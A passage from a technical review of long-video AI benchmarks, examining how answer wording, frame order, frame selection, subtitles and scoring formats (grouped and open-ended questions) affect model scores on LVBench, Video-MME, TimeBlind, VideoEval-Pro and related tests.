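| LongVideoBench | 75% | 74% | 79% | 80% | 54 | 43 |
| HERBench | 58% | 63% | 63% | 65% | 40 | 34 |
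| HLV-1K | 68% | 76% | 79% | 76% | 46 | 45 |
| TimeScope | 64% | 78% | 89% | 91% | 69 | 72 |
| ALLVB | 73% | 76% | 73% | 76% | 51 | 53 |
| HourVideo | 25% | 26% | 26% | 23% | −2 | 3 |

In the recount, only TimeScope, ALLVB and HourVideo still break, compared with all ten benchmarks in the main results. HLV-1K avoids breaking by one point. The recount somewhat favors the benchmarks, because the attackers still work from 32 frames. Captions of 600 frames would include more of the evidence and would surely improve the caption attacker's results.

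LVBench is among the benchmarks that gain most from extra frames, with Claude scoring 18 points higher at 600 frames than at 32. That fits a test of finding short clips. At 600 frames, the average LVBench video has a frame about every seven seconds, so few clues are missed. At 32 frames, most short clues are missed, but Claude still scores 32 points above chance, compared with 50 at 600 frames. The wording accounts for perhaps 12 of those 32 points. The other 20 must come from questions whose evidence stays on screen for a long time, or whose general setting is enough to rule out some options.

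A smaller model was also tested with up to 1,024 frames, at low resolution. Its scores kept improving beyond 512 frames only on TimeScope and its longer version, LongTimeScope. A small model may be unable to use more than 512 frames on the other benchmarks, so these results don't show that 512 are enough for them. Song and colleagues make the same point.

Video-Index also examined why Gemini 3.5 Flash got LVBench questions wrong with 32 frames. Judges agreed on the cause of 87 errors, and blamed the model for 69% of them, missing frames for 16% and the question or answer key for 15%. The share for missing frames must be too low, because the judges checked for missed evidence using at most 128 frames. On LVBench's average video, that is one frame every 32 seconds, which would miss about two in three ten-second clues. The 15% amounts to 13 faulty questions among the 300 sampled, or about 4%,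 which is close to the 6% of questions for which OnDeck AI's annotators changed the correct answer to another of the original options.

### The 840 hardest questions

Song and colleagues also used the attacks to build a new benchmark. They started from 381,614 multiple-choice questions and used two small Qwen models to remove every question that one of them could answer from the options, the text, a single frame, or 32 frames in order or shuffled. This removed 76% of the distinct questions. Lucky guesses probably account for many of these removals, so the figure isn't the share of faulty questions. If five attackers guessed independently among four options, at least one would answer correctly 76% of the time (1 − 0.75⁵). Luck has a smaller effect here because the real attackers make similar guesses and some of the screens average over several option orders.

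From what remained, they took the 3,000 questions on which the strongest attacker did worst and had Claude Opus 5 check the answers against the frames. In 205 of the first 840 questions, nearly a quarter, the frames contradicted the marked answer. No attacker gets a question right when its answer key is wrong, so a filter that keeps the questions attackers fail also collects mislabeled ones. LVBench's text filter must have done the same on a smaller scale.

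The final set has 840 questions from 76 benchmarks, with 210 for each of four groups of abilities. Eight of the questions come from LVBench. Random guessing would get 29.7% right on average.

| System | Input | Score | Without video |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Search agent | 79.3% | 18.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Search agent | 71.5% | 20.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Search agent | 70.6% | 24.9% |
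| Claude Opus 5 | Up to 512 frames | 56.8% | 21.3% |
| Human volunteers | Video | 55.0% | 17.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Search agent | 54.7% | 23.9% |
| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | Up to 512 frames | 19.0% | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Up to 512 frames | 9.5% | 1.4% |

The open models score below chance, which is worse than they would do by guessing. This is because Song and colleagues chose questions that small models get wrong, and other small models pick the same wrong options. This selection also inflates the gap between Claude and the open models. The gap is nearly 38 points here, but on a separate, unfiltered set of 827 questions, Claude scored 66.7% and Molmo2-8B 58.8%, a gap of about eight points.

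Three AI systems beat the human score of 55%, but that doesn't mean they understand video better than people do. For 219 of the 840 questions, all on videos of at least a minute, Claude could neither confirm nor rule out the marked answer, and the researchers kept those questions. If some of the marked answers are wrong, careful viewers lose points on them. Other questions are tedious. One shows about five minutes of somebody walking through a furniture store and asks how many price tags they have touched since closing a drawer. The marked answer is four, and no system got it right.

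The agents don't all seem to have answered the same questions, either. Tools raised Claude Opus 5's score by 19.8 points on the questions it answered both with and without them, but its two overall scores differ by only 13.8 points. The two differences would be equal if both versions had answered every question. GPT-6 Astra's lead of almost eight points over the next agent is probably real, but a one-point gap, like that between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, is too small to show which is better.

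Claude did not rank first, but its role in checking the answers may also have raised its score, since a question was more likely to be kept if Claude could find the evidence for its answer.

Long videos remain harder even for the best systems. With up to 512 frames, Claude Opus 5 scores 45.0% on the 282 questions that Song and colleagues class as long-video, compared with 56.8% overall. The three leading agents also do worse on videos over ten minutes, though GPT-6 Astra's score drops the least. Differences in how much footage the agents look at don't seem to explain their ranking, because Claude Fable 5.1 extracted far more images than GPT-6 Astra and still scored lower.

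## Does the order of events matter to the score?

Shuffling a video's frames destroys the order of events but changes nothing else, so it seems a clean test of whether a benchmark depends on that order. Song and colleagues tried it on 51 benchmarks, and on the median one a model kept 96% of its accuracy. By this test, most of the benchmarks don't depend on order. Some researchers blame the questions for results like this and others blame the models, and the 96% figure is consistent with either explanation.

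### VBenchComp: sorting questions by when models fail

Researchers at Apple built a tool called VBenchComp, which they describe in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*. It runs GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on every question and sorts the questions into four groups:

1. *LLM-answerable*: both models are right without the video.
2. *Semantic*: both models are right with the frames in order, and still right after two random shuffles. One example asks what speed a car's dashboard shows.
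3. *Temporal*: at least one model is right with the frames in order and wrong once they are shuffled. One example asks in which order a video introduces five craft projects.
4. *Others*: everything left over, including questions that are too hard for both models, need sound or make no sense.

| Benchmark | Questions | LLM-answerable | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVBench | 1,549 | 9% | 21% | 23% | 47% |
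| MLVU | 2,174 | 29% | 30% | 18% | 24% |
| LongVideoBench | 1,337 | 27% | 23% | 18% | 32% |
| Perception Test | 19,140 | 19% | 33% | 16% | 32% |
| Video-MME | 2,700 | 31% | 30% | 14% | 25% |
| EgoSchema | 500 | 27% | 36% | 9% | 28% |
| NExT-QA | 4,996 | 35% | 38% | 9% | 19% |

LVBench has the largest temporal share, but lucky guesses could account for much of that 23%. It also has by far the largest share of "others", and the two are probably connected. If both models can only guess at a question with four options, the chance that at least one of them guesses right with ordered frames and then wrong with shuffled ones is 26% if it has to miss after both shuffles, and 41% if one miss is enough. The true figure is lower because real models repeat their guesses more often than they would by chance. Still, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro each got only about a third of LVBench right in the original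 tests, so they must have guessed a lot. Running the models several times on the ordered frames would show how many answers change without any shuffling.

Luck matters less for the LLM-answerable group, though LVBench's 9% is barely above the 6% expected from two models guessing. The rule, like LVBench's own text filter, misses clues that only a stronger model can use, as the blind test in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* showed.

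The Apple researchers argue that an overall score can hide which model understands time better. Their main example is EgoSchema, where the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL beats LLaVA-Video by 65.8% to 61.8% overall but loses by 37.8% to 46.7% on the temporal questions. There are only 45 temporal questions, so LLaVA-Video's lead on them is four correct answers, 21 against 17. On the same questions, the small version of another model, LLaVA-OneVision, beats a version ten times larger by eight answers, which is more likely noise than a real effect of model size. The finding that most of Qwen2-VL's overall lead comes from the LLM-answerable group is better supported, since that group accounts for 17 of the 20 questions by which it leads.

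The models ranked in almost the same order when the researchers kept only the semantic and temporal questions, dropping nearly half the total. They conclude that the dropped questions were largely redundant. This is weak evidence about whether the order of events affects scores, though, because semantic questions outnumber temporal ones in every benchmark except LVBench, by four to one in NExT-QA. The researchers don't give model scores by question group for LVBench.

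### TempCore: does it matter which frames the model gets?

Another approach leaves the order alone and changes which frames the model receives. Ok and Lee (2025), in *TempCore*, do this for six benchmarks, in four steps:

1. An image-and-text model rates how well each frame matches the question together with its correct answer.
2. Eight video models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, answer from the 32 best-matching frames and again from the 32 worst-matching ones.
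3. Each question gets a *frame selection sensitivity*: the share of models that are right with the best frames, minus the share that are right with the worst. A question counts as sensitive if this is above 0.15 or below −0.15, which with eight models means a net change of at least two.
4. The models also answer with a plain gray image in place of the video. If half or more of them are right, the question drops out as solvable from the text.

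Across six benchmarks, the share of questions that need visual input and are sensitive to the choice of frames ranges from 5.5% on MVBench, which uses short clips, to 31.0% on MLVU. The share is 19.5% on LongVideoBench and 25.6% on Video-MME. LVBench isn't among the six.

These figures include questions on which the "best" frames made the models do worse, such as 5.8% of MLVU. Ok and Lee keep them because human raters judged such questions to depend more on time than the insensitive ones. But chance should harm about as many questions as it helps, so the share of harmed questions is also a rough estimate of the share helped by chance. Subtracting the harmed share from the helped share leaves about 19% of MLVU, 18% of Video-MME and 11% of LongVideoBench.

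A question that all eight models get wrong with both sets of frames has a sensitivity of zero, so the low shares don't mean that the remaining questions are easy or that any frame will do. These small models got fewer than half of Video-MME's questions right from evenly spaced frames. Testing stronger models would probably reveal more sensitive questions.

Ok and Lee's label "temporally sensitive" is also a little misleading. A question about the number on a runner's shirt would qualify, since a model needs the frame that shows the shirt, but the order of the frames doesn't affect the answer. TempCore mostly measures whether a model has to find the right moment. Ok and Lee acknowledge this and say they don't claim to measure temporal reasoning.

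### What order adds on Video-MME and on TempCompass

Lee (2026), in *Accuracy Without Grounding*, gave sixteen open models the same 600 Video-MME questions under four conditions: a black screen, one frame, shuffled frames and the original video. (This is Jae Joong Lee of Purdue University, not the Lee of TempCore.) Four of the sixteen show the range:

| Model | Black screen | One frame | Shuffled | Original | Gain from order |
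|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 37.7% | 48.2% | 62.5% | 70.3% | +7.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 33.3% | 42.5% | 57.2% | 63.0% | +5.8 |
| LLaVA-Video-7B | 35.1% | 44.3% | 62.8% | 63.8% | +1.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 40.7% | 48.8% | 52.2% | 51.4% | −0.8 |

For most models, the largest gain in accuracy comes from seeing many frames instead of one. Seeing the frames in order adds only 2.3 points on average across all sixteen models, and Lee describes this gain as approximately zero throughout. But for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the most accurate of them, frame order accounts for about a quarter of the gain over a black screen.

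Lee writes in one passage that no current architecture uses temporal order at this sampling rate, and in another that the small gains reflect the quality of the benchmark, not the ability of the models. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Lee also varied the frame rate from one frame every two seconds to 24 per second to rule out sparse sampling as the cause. But that test compared the video with a black screen, so it doesn't show whether order would matter more with denser frames.

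A better clue comes from testing similar models on questions written to be about time. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) used TempCompass, a set of 1,580 questions about short clips, to measure how many points models gain from seeing the full video instead of one frame, and how many from seeing the frames in order instead of shuffled. Each cell gives the gain for Molmo2 and then for Qwen3-VL, averaged over model sizes.

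| What the question is about | Gain from several frames | Gain from their order |
|---|---|---|
| How an object changes | +46 / +52 | +37 / +37 |
| Which event comes first | +29 / +21 | +33 / +30 |
| Direction of movement | +17 / +19 | +14 / +12 |
| Speed | +11 / +11 | +5 / +1 |
| Which action takes place | +9 / +5 | +1 / +1 |

(The second row gains more from order than from extra frames because the single frame was the first one, which often gives away what happened first.)

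Answering questions about speed takes several frames but hardly depends on their order, while questions about change require both. Qwen3-VL-8B, which appears in both Lee's and Rahman's studies, gains 30 points from frame order on TempCompass, which a model that ignored order could not do. Its result on Video-MME therefore probably has more to do with the questions, or with the sparse frames Lee used for those longer videos, than with an inability to use order.

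### Why an unchanged score proves so little

A benchmark can test time even if shuffling the frames barely changes a model's score, although people usually infer from such a result that it doesn't. The score could stay the same for at least three other reasons. The model may ignore order and so get questions about time wrong whether or not the frames are shuffled. It may work out the order from the content, since raw batter comes before a cake. Or it may read the order from timestamps.

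#### Filling in the usual order

Models fill in the usual order of events even when it's wrong. Rahman showed seven models 95 clips that run backwards, as if they were normal videos. For six of the seven, 59% to 75% of errors matched the forward version of events, compared with about 37% if the errors had been random. One clip was a construction film in reverse, so the building appeared to be demolished, but the models answered that it was being built.

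Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvOrderBench*, found the same pattern in ordinary video. They gave models a few frames that don't show which of two actions came first. For example, a lamp is off and a notebook is closed at the start, and by the end the lamp is on and the notebook is open. Many open models named an order anyway, and were right more often than chance. A benchmark without an "unclear" option would count those correct answers as temporal understanding.

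#### Reading the clock

Software often writes a time in front of each frame before passing it to the model. If each frame keeps its time when somebody shuffles them, the model still has the full order in text. Shuffling would then barely lower scores on LVBench's temporal grounding questions, which often name a time. Some footage also has a clock in the picture, which stays visible after shuffling. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026) describes a check for this on generated clips. Shuffling lowered the scores of two of the three models by about ten points, and leaving out the questions about the on-screen clock changed that drop by no more than about a point, so the clock hid little of the effect of shuffling. It might hide more in footage such as a football match with the score and the minute in the corner.

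#### The control that separates them

The most useful control is a second video with the same content in a different order, for which the correct answer is different. Each explanation predicts something else:

| Why the score survived shuffling | What happens with the second video |
|---|---|
| The question needs no order | Nobody can make such a video, because the correct answer stays the same |
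| The model ignores order | It gives the same answer to both videos |
| The model fills in the usual order | It gives the same answer to both, and the answer is the more familiar sequence |
| The model reads timestamps | It tells the videos apart until the timestamps are removed or scrambled |

The easiest way to test whether a model uses the order of events is to play the clip backwards and mark each reply against both the forward and the reversed answer, as Rahman recommends. If a model reads order, shuffling the video can only push it toward chance, while reversing the video pushes it to the wrong answer. *From Knowing to Judging Temporal Relations in Video LLM-as-a-Judge via Self-Generated Comparisons* (2026) reports that the ability of models trained to judge claims about videos to tell right from wrong claims about order fell toward chance with shuffled frames and below chance with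 reversed ones.

Rahman went further and separated two sources of order inside the model. Every frame comes with position codes, numbers that tell the model where the frame belongs in the sequence. Rahman reversed the frames but left the codes running forward, and asked which way something moved, with four options. Qwen3-VL-8B gave the answer for the reversed video 65% of the time, so it went by the pictures. Molmo2-8B gave the answer for the forward video, which it had not seen, 67% of the time. When the codes ran backwards along with the frames, it mostly reported the backwards movement. The two models have similar scores on TempCompass and lose similar amounts to shuffling, and neither result reveals this difference. (The test needs access to a model's internals, so nobody outside the companies can run it on Gemini or GPT.)

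A large drop in score after shuffling is easier to interpret than no drop. *VIRA-Bench* (2026), a test built on online tutoring videos, shuffled the frames but kept the transcript in order. Five models' scores fell by 16 to 30 points on questions about the sequence of events, and by less consistent amounts on questions about causes and feedback. It still helps to compare such a drop with the drop from removing the evidence altogether. On the brief events in *Moment-Video* (2026), three models lost 2 to 8 points when the frames were shuffled and 8 to 15 when the frames showing the event were deleted, so seeing the event affected their scores more than seeing the frames in order.

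Small samples also make it hard to tell whether order matters. *What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports 41 comparisons between ordered and shuffled frames, and 38 show no clear difference. One of its test sets has only 105 questions, so each score is uncertain by about ten points either way, and a real effect of five points would go undetected.

### TimeBlind: two videos that differ only in time

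*TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 600 test items, each with two short clips that show the same people, objects and background. For example, one clip shows a person shaking a cup and the other shows the same person holding it still. Each item also has two questions, and the correct answer to each question differs between the clips. A model gets credit for an item only if it answers both questions correctly for both clips. Guessing at random between two answers would earn credit 6.3% of the time.

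| Input | Single questions correct | Whole instances correct |
|---|---|---|
| Humans, video | 99.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, video | 76.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5, video | 77.3% | 46.3% |
| GPT-5, one random frame | 52.2% | 4.5% |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5, no video | 47.3% | 1.5% |

With shuffled frames, GPT-5 falls to chance on single questions, as it should if every question depends on time. The blind score of 1.5% is below the coin-toss rate because, without the video, the model receives the same input for both clips. If it gives the same answer each time, it is right once and wrong once, so it fails the instance. It can pass only by changing its answers at random. Clues in the wording don't help, so the design doesn't need a text filter like LVBench's.

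Much of the gap between 77.3% and the headline figure of 46.3% comes from guessing. Single questions have two options, so correcting for guessing lowers 77.3% to about 55%, and the stricter scoring takes off only about eight more points. Sampling also explains part of the failure, because the clips average 8.5 seconds and the models got one frame per second. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro reached 56.2% and GPT-5 51.0%, though both did worse at ten. These models are from 2025, and newer ones may well do better. But the gap to human viewers is more than 40 points on clips of a few seconds, which is too large to be explained by a few missed frames.

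### Could anyone pair hour-long videos?

Li and colleagues say that reasoning over minutes or hours is outside TimeBlind's scope. Extending the benchmark to long videos would be hard mostly because of the labor involved. People filmed 58% of the clips for the benchmark, 18% come from simulations such as game engines, and the remaining 24% come from internet videos, with paired clips taken from different parts of the same video. All 1,200 clips together last under three hours, and checking them took 62 hours. The same number of videos at LVBench's average length would last about 1,370 hours, and having two reviewers watch all of it would take more than a year of full-time work in total.

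Editing existing videos to change the order of events would take far less work. Swapping two dogs' acts in LVBench's talent-show video would give a second hour-long video with the same content but reverse the answer to "Which of these two dogs performs first?" One recording could supply many such pairs. Reviewers would only have to check the cuts and look for traces of the original order, such as a presenter who introduces "our final act", a clock on the wall or a transcript that no longer matches.

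Swapping two events works only where their order is arbitrary. Two dog acts can change places, but a cartoon heroine can't escape before somebody captures her. So edited pairs would test whether a model knows when events happened in a long video, not whether it understands how one led to another. A search agent could do well on them by finding both acts and comparing their times. That still takes two separate clips, which is more than most LVBench questions need.

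For stories, the approach in EvOrderBench is more promising, because it keeps the episode and the question fixed and varies only the frames. Feng and colleagues built 579 families of inputs. In each family, one set of four frames shows which action came first and another set of four from the same episode doesn't, so the correct answer changes from an order to "unclear". The best open models ordered events nearly as well as the Gemini and GPT models. When the frames didn't show the order, the best open models correctly answered "unclear" at most 83% of the time, while the Gemini and GPT models did so at least 90% of the time.

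Those episodes are short, with a median of 17 seconds between the first frame and the last. To do the same with a film, a researcher would have to cut the scenes that answer a question from the video itself, because a search agent picks its own frames. The researcher would also have to find every other place that reveals the answer, such as a later conversation about what happened. LVBench's marked clue durations would help, but they cover only one stretch per question.

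Knowing the usual order of events doesn't help with some long-video questions, even when the video is unedited. *Do Video-LLMs Actually Watch?* (2026) uses a task from the InfiniBench benchmark in which a model must put a named character's outfits from a full TV episode in chronological order. Outfits have no natural sequence, so a model that gets them right has probably found several scenes and kept track of when each took place, unless the answer options revealed the order.

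## Video-MME, Video-MME-v2 and VideoEval-Pro: changing how answers are scored

Benchmark builders can keep answer options from giving the answers away by writing more and better options, scoring questions in groups so that a lucky answer adds little to the score, or hiding the options and having a language model grade free-text answers. Each change lowers the scores, but a lower score isn't necessarily a better measurement.

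### Video-MME and its subtitles

*Video-MME* (Fu, Dai and colleagues, 2024) contains 900 YouTube videos totaling 254 hours. The videos cover six domains (knowledge, film and television, sports, artistic performance, everyday life and multilingual videos) and 30 narrower classes, such as astronomy, esports and magic shows. There are 300 videos in each of three length bands: under two minutes, 4 to 15 minutes, and 30 to 60 minutes.

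Annotators with a research background in the field watched each video in full and wrote three questions with four options each, 2,700 questions in total. These fall into 12 types, including counting, action recognition, spatial reasoning and summarising. Questions about short videos mostly concern perception, while those about long videos lean towards temporal reasoning. Lower scores on long videos may therefore reflect harder questions as well as greater length.

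Fu and colleagues measured temporal certificates, the footage a person must see to be sure of an answer, on a sample of three videos per class. They also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model at the time, with three kinds of input:

| Length band | Average length | Median certificate | Frames only | Frames and subtitles | Frames and audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 81 s | 26 s | 81.7% | 84.5% | 83.6% |
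| Medium | 516 s | 165 s | 74.3% | 81.0% | 79.5% |
| Long | 2,467 s | 891 s | 67.4% | 77.4% | 73.6% |
| All | 1,018 s | n/a | 75.0% | 81.3% | 79.4% |

The median certificate for long videos is 891 seconds, so a person needs about 15 minutes of footage to verify a typical answer. In LVBench, by contrast, six in ten questions have a clue shorter than 30 seconds. But a model can pick the right option from much less footage than a person needs to verify it. In *Video-Index*, Claude Opus 5 did so for 80% of the sampled questions with 32 frames.

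The text-only filter seems to have been weak. A reviewer gave each question to Gemini 1.5 Pro without the video, and the annotators rewrote those it could answer. One such question was about the greatest achievement in 2022 of Argentina's number 10, which anybody who follows football can answer. Fu and colleagues report that Gemini then scored under 15% without the video. As with LVBench, this is weak evidence that the filter worked, because the same model did the filtering. Gemini may also have seen only the questions, in which case the filter couldn't catch clues in the options. By 2026, a model scored 57% without the video.

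#### Why subtitles change the test

Subtitles raised Gemini's score by 2.8 points on short videos and 10.1 points on long ones. This cut the gap between the two from 14.3 points to 7.1, so about half of Gemini's apparent weakness on long videos disappeared when it could read what people said.

The subtitles of a long video average about 6,500 words, which fit easily into a modern model's context window, and they cover every minute. A model given only frames may never receive the visual clue it needs, because it can fall in the gaps between them, but with subtitles the model can often look for the answer in text, which language models do well. The gain from subtitles was largest on long sports videos, at 19.2 points, probably because commentators describe the match as it happens. On long films and TV programmes it was only 1.3 points.

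Some questions need both the frames and the subtitles. One asks for a departure date, which a viewer has to work out from a date on the screen and what the speaker says. But the score doesn't separate these questions from those that can be answered from the subtitles alone. All three of Fu and colleagues' conditions include the frames, and a run with subtitles and no frames would have shown how many questions need only the subtitles.

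The size of the gain also depends on how much of the transcript a model gets. Gemini received all of it. The other models received only the lines that matched their sampled frames, so VILA-1.5, which took eight frames, got eight lines or so and gained 0.4 points. GPT-4o, with 384 frames, gained 5.3. Two Video-MME scores can therefore differ by six points for the same model because one run included subtitles, and it's worth checking which version a company has published. (Fu and colleagues also highlight a 16.7-point gain on long multilingual videos. Their percentages fit a group of only 24 questions, so this is a gain of four.)

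### Video-MME-v2: four questions scored together

*Video-MME-v2* (Fu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), released in April, is the successor to Video-MME. It has 800 videos with four questions each, for 3,200 in total. Each question has up to eight options, so guessing scores about 12.5% instead of 25%. The new benchmark is harder than the old one, but its videos no longer reach an hour. They average 10.4 minutes, and 99% last under 20.

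Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent 3,300 hours on the questions, about an hour per question. Every question has at least one wrong answer option that fits part of the evidence but contradicts a detail. The team gave draft questions to Gemini 3 Pro without the video and removed those it could answer. To reduce the chance that models had trained on the videos, the team chose mostly recent ones, over 80% from 2025 or later, and excluded well-known films and the biggest influencers' flagship videos.

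These measures helped. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports that Gemini 3.6 Flash scores about 14 points above chance on the new version without the video, while the best blind score on the original was 32 points above chance.

#### How the group score works

The four questions about a video form a group, and there are two kinds:

- A *consistency* group tests one skill from several sides. For a fitness tutorial, one question concerns the order of the exercises and another the order of movements within a single exercise. If a model gets *N* of the four right, the group scores (*N*/4)².
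- A *coherence* group follows a chain of reasoning. In a film where a character fakes a death, the questions move from the signs of the death, to details that don't fit, to the purpose of the deception, to the conclusion. Only the unbroken run of correct answers from the first question counts.

Take a model that gets three of the four right. Flat scoring, where every question counts equally, gives it 75%. In a consistency group it gets (3/4)² = 9/16, or 56.25%, whichever question it missed. In a coherence group the position of the mistake decides the result. Fu, Yuan and colleagues give the square only for consistency groups and don't say whether it also applies to the run, so the table shows both readings:

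| Question missed | Answers that count | Score without squaring | Score with squaring |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Second | 1 | 25% | 6.25% |
| Third | 2 | 50% | 25% |
| Fourth | 3 | 75% | 56.25% |

The cut-off is meant to deny credit for a conclusion the model reached without the preceding steps. It also lowers the score of a model that misses one visual detail at the start but understands the rest of the plot.

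#### What the group score adds

Gemini 3.6 Flash scores 68.2% on flat accuracy and 51.5% on the group score. Without the video, it scores 26.7% and 10.2%, which are 39% and 20% of its full scores. Group scoring therefore makes it harder to earn points from the wording alone.

Fu, Yuan and colleagues go further. Gemini 3 Pro, their best model, falls from 66.1% to 49.4%, and they take this fall as a sign that models fail to answer related questions consistently. But squaring lowers the score of any model that gets some groups partly right, whether or not it is inconsistent. Suppose a model has the same probability *p* of answering each question correctly, and its four answers have nothing to do with each other. Its expected score on a consistency group is

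*p*² + *p*(1 − *p*)/4.

The last column below applies this formula to the published flat scores.

| System | Flat accuracy | Group score | Expected if the four answers were unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.9% | 90.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 68.2% | 51.5% | 51.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.1% | 49.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.6% | 37.0% | 37.1% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, no video | 26.7% | 10.2% | 12.0% |
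| LLaVA-Video-7B | 24.0% | 9.7% | 10.3% |

The formula predicts a system's group score from its flat accuracy to within about two points. This close fit must be partly luck, because the formula ignores both the cut-off in coherence groups, which lowers scores, and the easier first questions in those groups, which raise them. The paper's "robustness ratio", which is the group score divided by flat accuracy, also rises automatically with accuracy, so a small model's low ratio mostly reflects that it gets fewer questions right.

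This could mean that models have no stable skills, so that success on one question doesn't predict success on the next. It could also mean that the four questions aren't closely related. One group about an animated film covers the colour of an assassin's cloak, the animal a monster resembles, a man's eye colour and the weapons in another scene. Someone might remember any of these and forget the others. People show the same pattern as the models, which makes missing skills a less convincing explanation.

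The group score exaggerates differences in accuracy. The gap between people and Gemini 3 Pro is 29 points on flat accuracy and 41 on the group score. The models rank in almost the same order on both measures, and where two near the top swap places, the differences are under one point.

#### Three levels, with and without sound

Each question belongs to one of three levels: collecting visual information, following changes over time, and complex reasoning such as interpreting a plot. Gemini 3 Pro's group scores at these levels are 64.0, 50.0 and 40.6. Fu, Yuan and colleagues conclude that errors at the lower levels carry over into the higher ones. This is plausible, but scores would also fall if the higher-level questions were harder. Without sound, Gemini 3 Pro's score does not fall between the first two levels, going from 43.2 to 45.4.

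Removing sound lowers scores most on the first level because some of its questions are designed to require it, such as those that identify a moment by a noise and then ask what is on screen. Across all levels, sound adds 11.2 points to Gemini 3 Pro's group score. More frames also help, as the largest Qwen3.5 model scored 30.6 with 64 frames and 39.1 with 512.

Letting models reason at length before they answer has a less predictable effect. It usually helps more when subtitles are available, but one small model, KimiVL, lost 3.3 points with or without them. These results fit Fu, Yuan and colleagues' view that current models reason mainly over text.

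### VideoEval-Pro: the same questions without the options

Ma, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *VideoEval-Pro*, took the opposite approach and removed the options. They started with 5,562 multiple-choice questions from LVBench, Video-MME, MLVU and LongVideoBench. The correct option became the reference answer and the distractors were thrown away. Then they filtered the questions in four steps:

1. They dropped every question about a video of ten minutes or less.
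2. They dropped questions whose options average more than five words, because long answers are hard to mark.
3. They asked Gemini 2.0 Flash whether each question still makes sense without its options. This was to remove questions that compare the options, name a timestamp or depend on subtitles.
4. They gave Gemini 2.0 Flash one random frame and asked each question twice, with and without the options. If it was right both times, they dropped the question as too easy.

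VideoEval-Pro has 1,289 questions about 465 videos that average 38 minutes. LVBench supplied 714 of the questions (55%), a little under half of LVBench's total. The reference answers average 2.1 words.

The filters limit what the benchmark can test. The second step, for example, removes any question whose answer is a two-minute explanation of someone's motives. Ma, Ren and colleagues say that the benchmark's questions require understanding the entire video, but they classify 59% as "local perception", which means finding something in a short clip. Another 11% need reasoning about a short clip, 9% are counting problems, and 21% need reasoning over the whole video. Removing the answer options makes guessing harder, but it doesn't make LVBench's questions depend on long stretches of video.

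#### How far the scores drop

GPT-4o marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and the score is the share it marks correct. The results page of TIGER-Lab's *VideoEval-Pro* lists 28 models, seven more than the paper, with their scores on the same questions in both formats. The middle column shows the multiple-choice score after the usual correction for guessing, with chance at 24.6%.

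| Model | With options | With options, corrected for guessing | Without options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.1% | 59% | 44.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 64.0% | 52% | 40.8% |
| GPT-4o | 59.5% | 46% | 34.2% |
| InternVideo2.5 | 53.2% | 38% | 27.2% |
| InternVL3 | 48.4% | 32% | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 46.9% | 30% | 27.7% |
| Video-LLaVA | 27.7% | 4% | 11.0% |

Ma, Ren and colleagues describe drops of more than 25%. The average drop is about 23 percentage points, and only six of the 28 models lose more than 25 points. Relative to its multiple-choice score, every model loses more than a third.

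Lucky guesses explain much of the drop. Gemini 2.5 Pro loses 25 points, and the correction for guessing accounts for 10 of them. Qwen2.5-VL loses 19, and the correction accounts for 17. The correction isn't exact, since Video-LLaVA scores higher without options than the correction predicts. A weak model can also guess a two-word answer without options, especially a small number or a common colour. For the stronger models, the correction leaves 10 to 15 points unexplained. The options may contain clues, the judge may be strict, or the options may help a model that has only partial information about a scene.

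#### Whether the rankings hold

In VideoEval-Pro's published table, models that score higher on multiple-choice questions also tend to score higher on open-ended ones. The five best models are the same in both formats and in the same order, and the rank correlation across all 28 models is 0.96, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This contradicts the paper's claim that higher multiple-choice scores don't lead to higher open-ended scores.

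The reversal in the paper's example is real but small. InternVL2.5 and InternVL3 beat Qwen2.5-VL by about 1.5 points when questions include answer options and lose to it by three points when they don't. With 1,289 questions, a 1.5-point lead could easily be luck. Qwen2.5-VL also moves furthest of any model when the options are removed, from 19th place to 12th.

A model's rank also depends on the number of frames it is given. The results page lists each model's best score across several frame counts. Qwen2.5-VL reached 27.7% with 512 frames, while LLaVA-Video reached 24.2% with 64. *VirtueBench* (2026), which introduces another benchmark, reports in its supplement its own test of both models at 64 frames, in which LLaVA-Video scored 23.9% and Qwen2.5-VL only 14.8%.

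Search agents are a better example of a changed ranking. On Video-MME-v2, Piercy and colleagues found that Active Video Perception beat Deep Video Discovery by 14 points, 59.4% to 45.0%, when the agents were given answer options. Without options, it scored lower, with 27.0% against 31.2% under one judge and 26.2% against 26.9% under another. The second difference is too small to matter, but the 14-point lead disappeared under both judges.

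#### What more frames do

Models score about 10% on VideoEval-Pro when given one frame, and their scores rise steadily with more frames. On Video-MME, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Qwen2.5-VL both score around 50% from a single frame, and extra frames sometimes lower their scores. Ma, Ren and colleagues see this as evidence that VideoEval-Pro is the better test of long-video understanding.

Scores start low partly because the last filter removed questions that Gemini 2.0 Flash could answer from one frame. Claude Opus 5 also gained about 20 points from extra frames when *Video-Index* tested it on VideoEval-Pro with answer options, so the open-ended format isn't the main reason scores rise steadily with more frames. Longer videos and short clues would explain the gains in both formats.

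### Is free text simply harder, and who marks it?

Open-ended scores are lower because writing an answer is harder than recognising one, and the exact figure depends on the judge. Both points matter more for some uses of the scores than for others.

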